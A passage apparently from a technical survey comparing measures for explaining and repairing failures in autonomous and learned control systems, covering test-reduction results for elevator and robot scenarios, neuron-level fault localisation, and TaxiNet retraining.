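| Success of the repair | Share of failing runs that pass afterwards | A repair can work for reasons unrelated to the explanation |

These measures often conflict. Leaving out the last step of Elimelech and colleagues' search, for instance, saves simulations but makes the explanations larger.

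Valle and colleagues report three of the measures side by side. They define the reduction of a test as

$$1 - \frac{t_{\text{short}}}{t_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $t$ is the time that the test takes to reach the failure, so cutting 200 seconds to 20 gives 0.9. One version of their method looks for starting points at which all the lifts are standing still. In one building scenario, it produced significantly shorter tests than the version without this rule. In another, it took about 2,600 seconds longer on average without a significant gain in either reduction or reproduction rate. On the robot's tracks it made no significant difference, perhaps because a moving robot seldom reaches a comparable resting state.

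How well a method finds injected faults can be an even poorer guide to whether the repair works. Tactical's lists of suspicious neurons missed most of the faulty ones, yet adjusting the listed neurons repaired every controller on which Lyu and colleagues tried this.

A better test of an explanation's practical value would compare two repairs of the same size, one guided by the explanation and one not, on new scenes, including some that the unrepaired system passes. The TaxiNet retraining came close to this comparison, and the diagnosis there added only three or four percentage points to the success rate.
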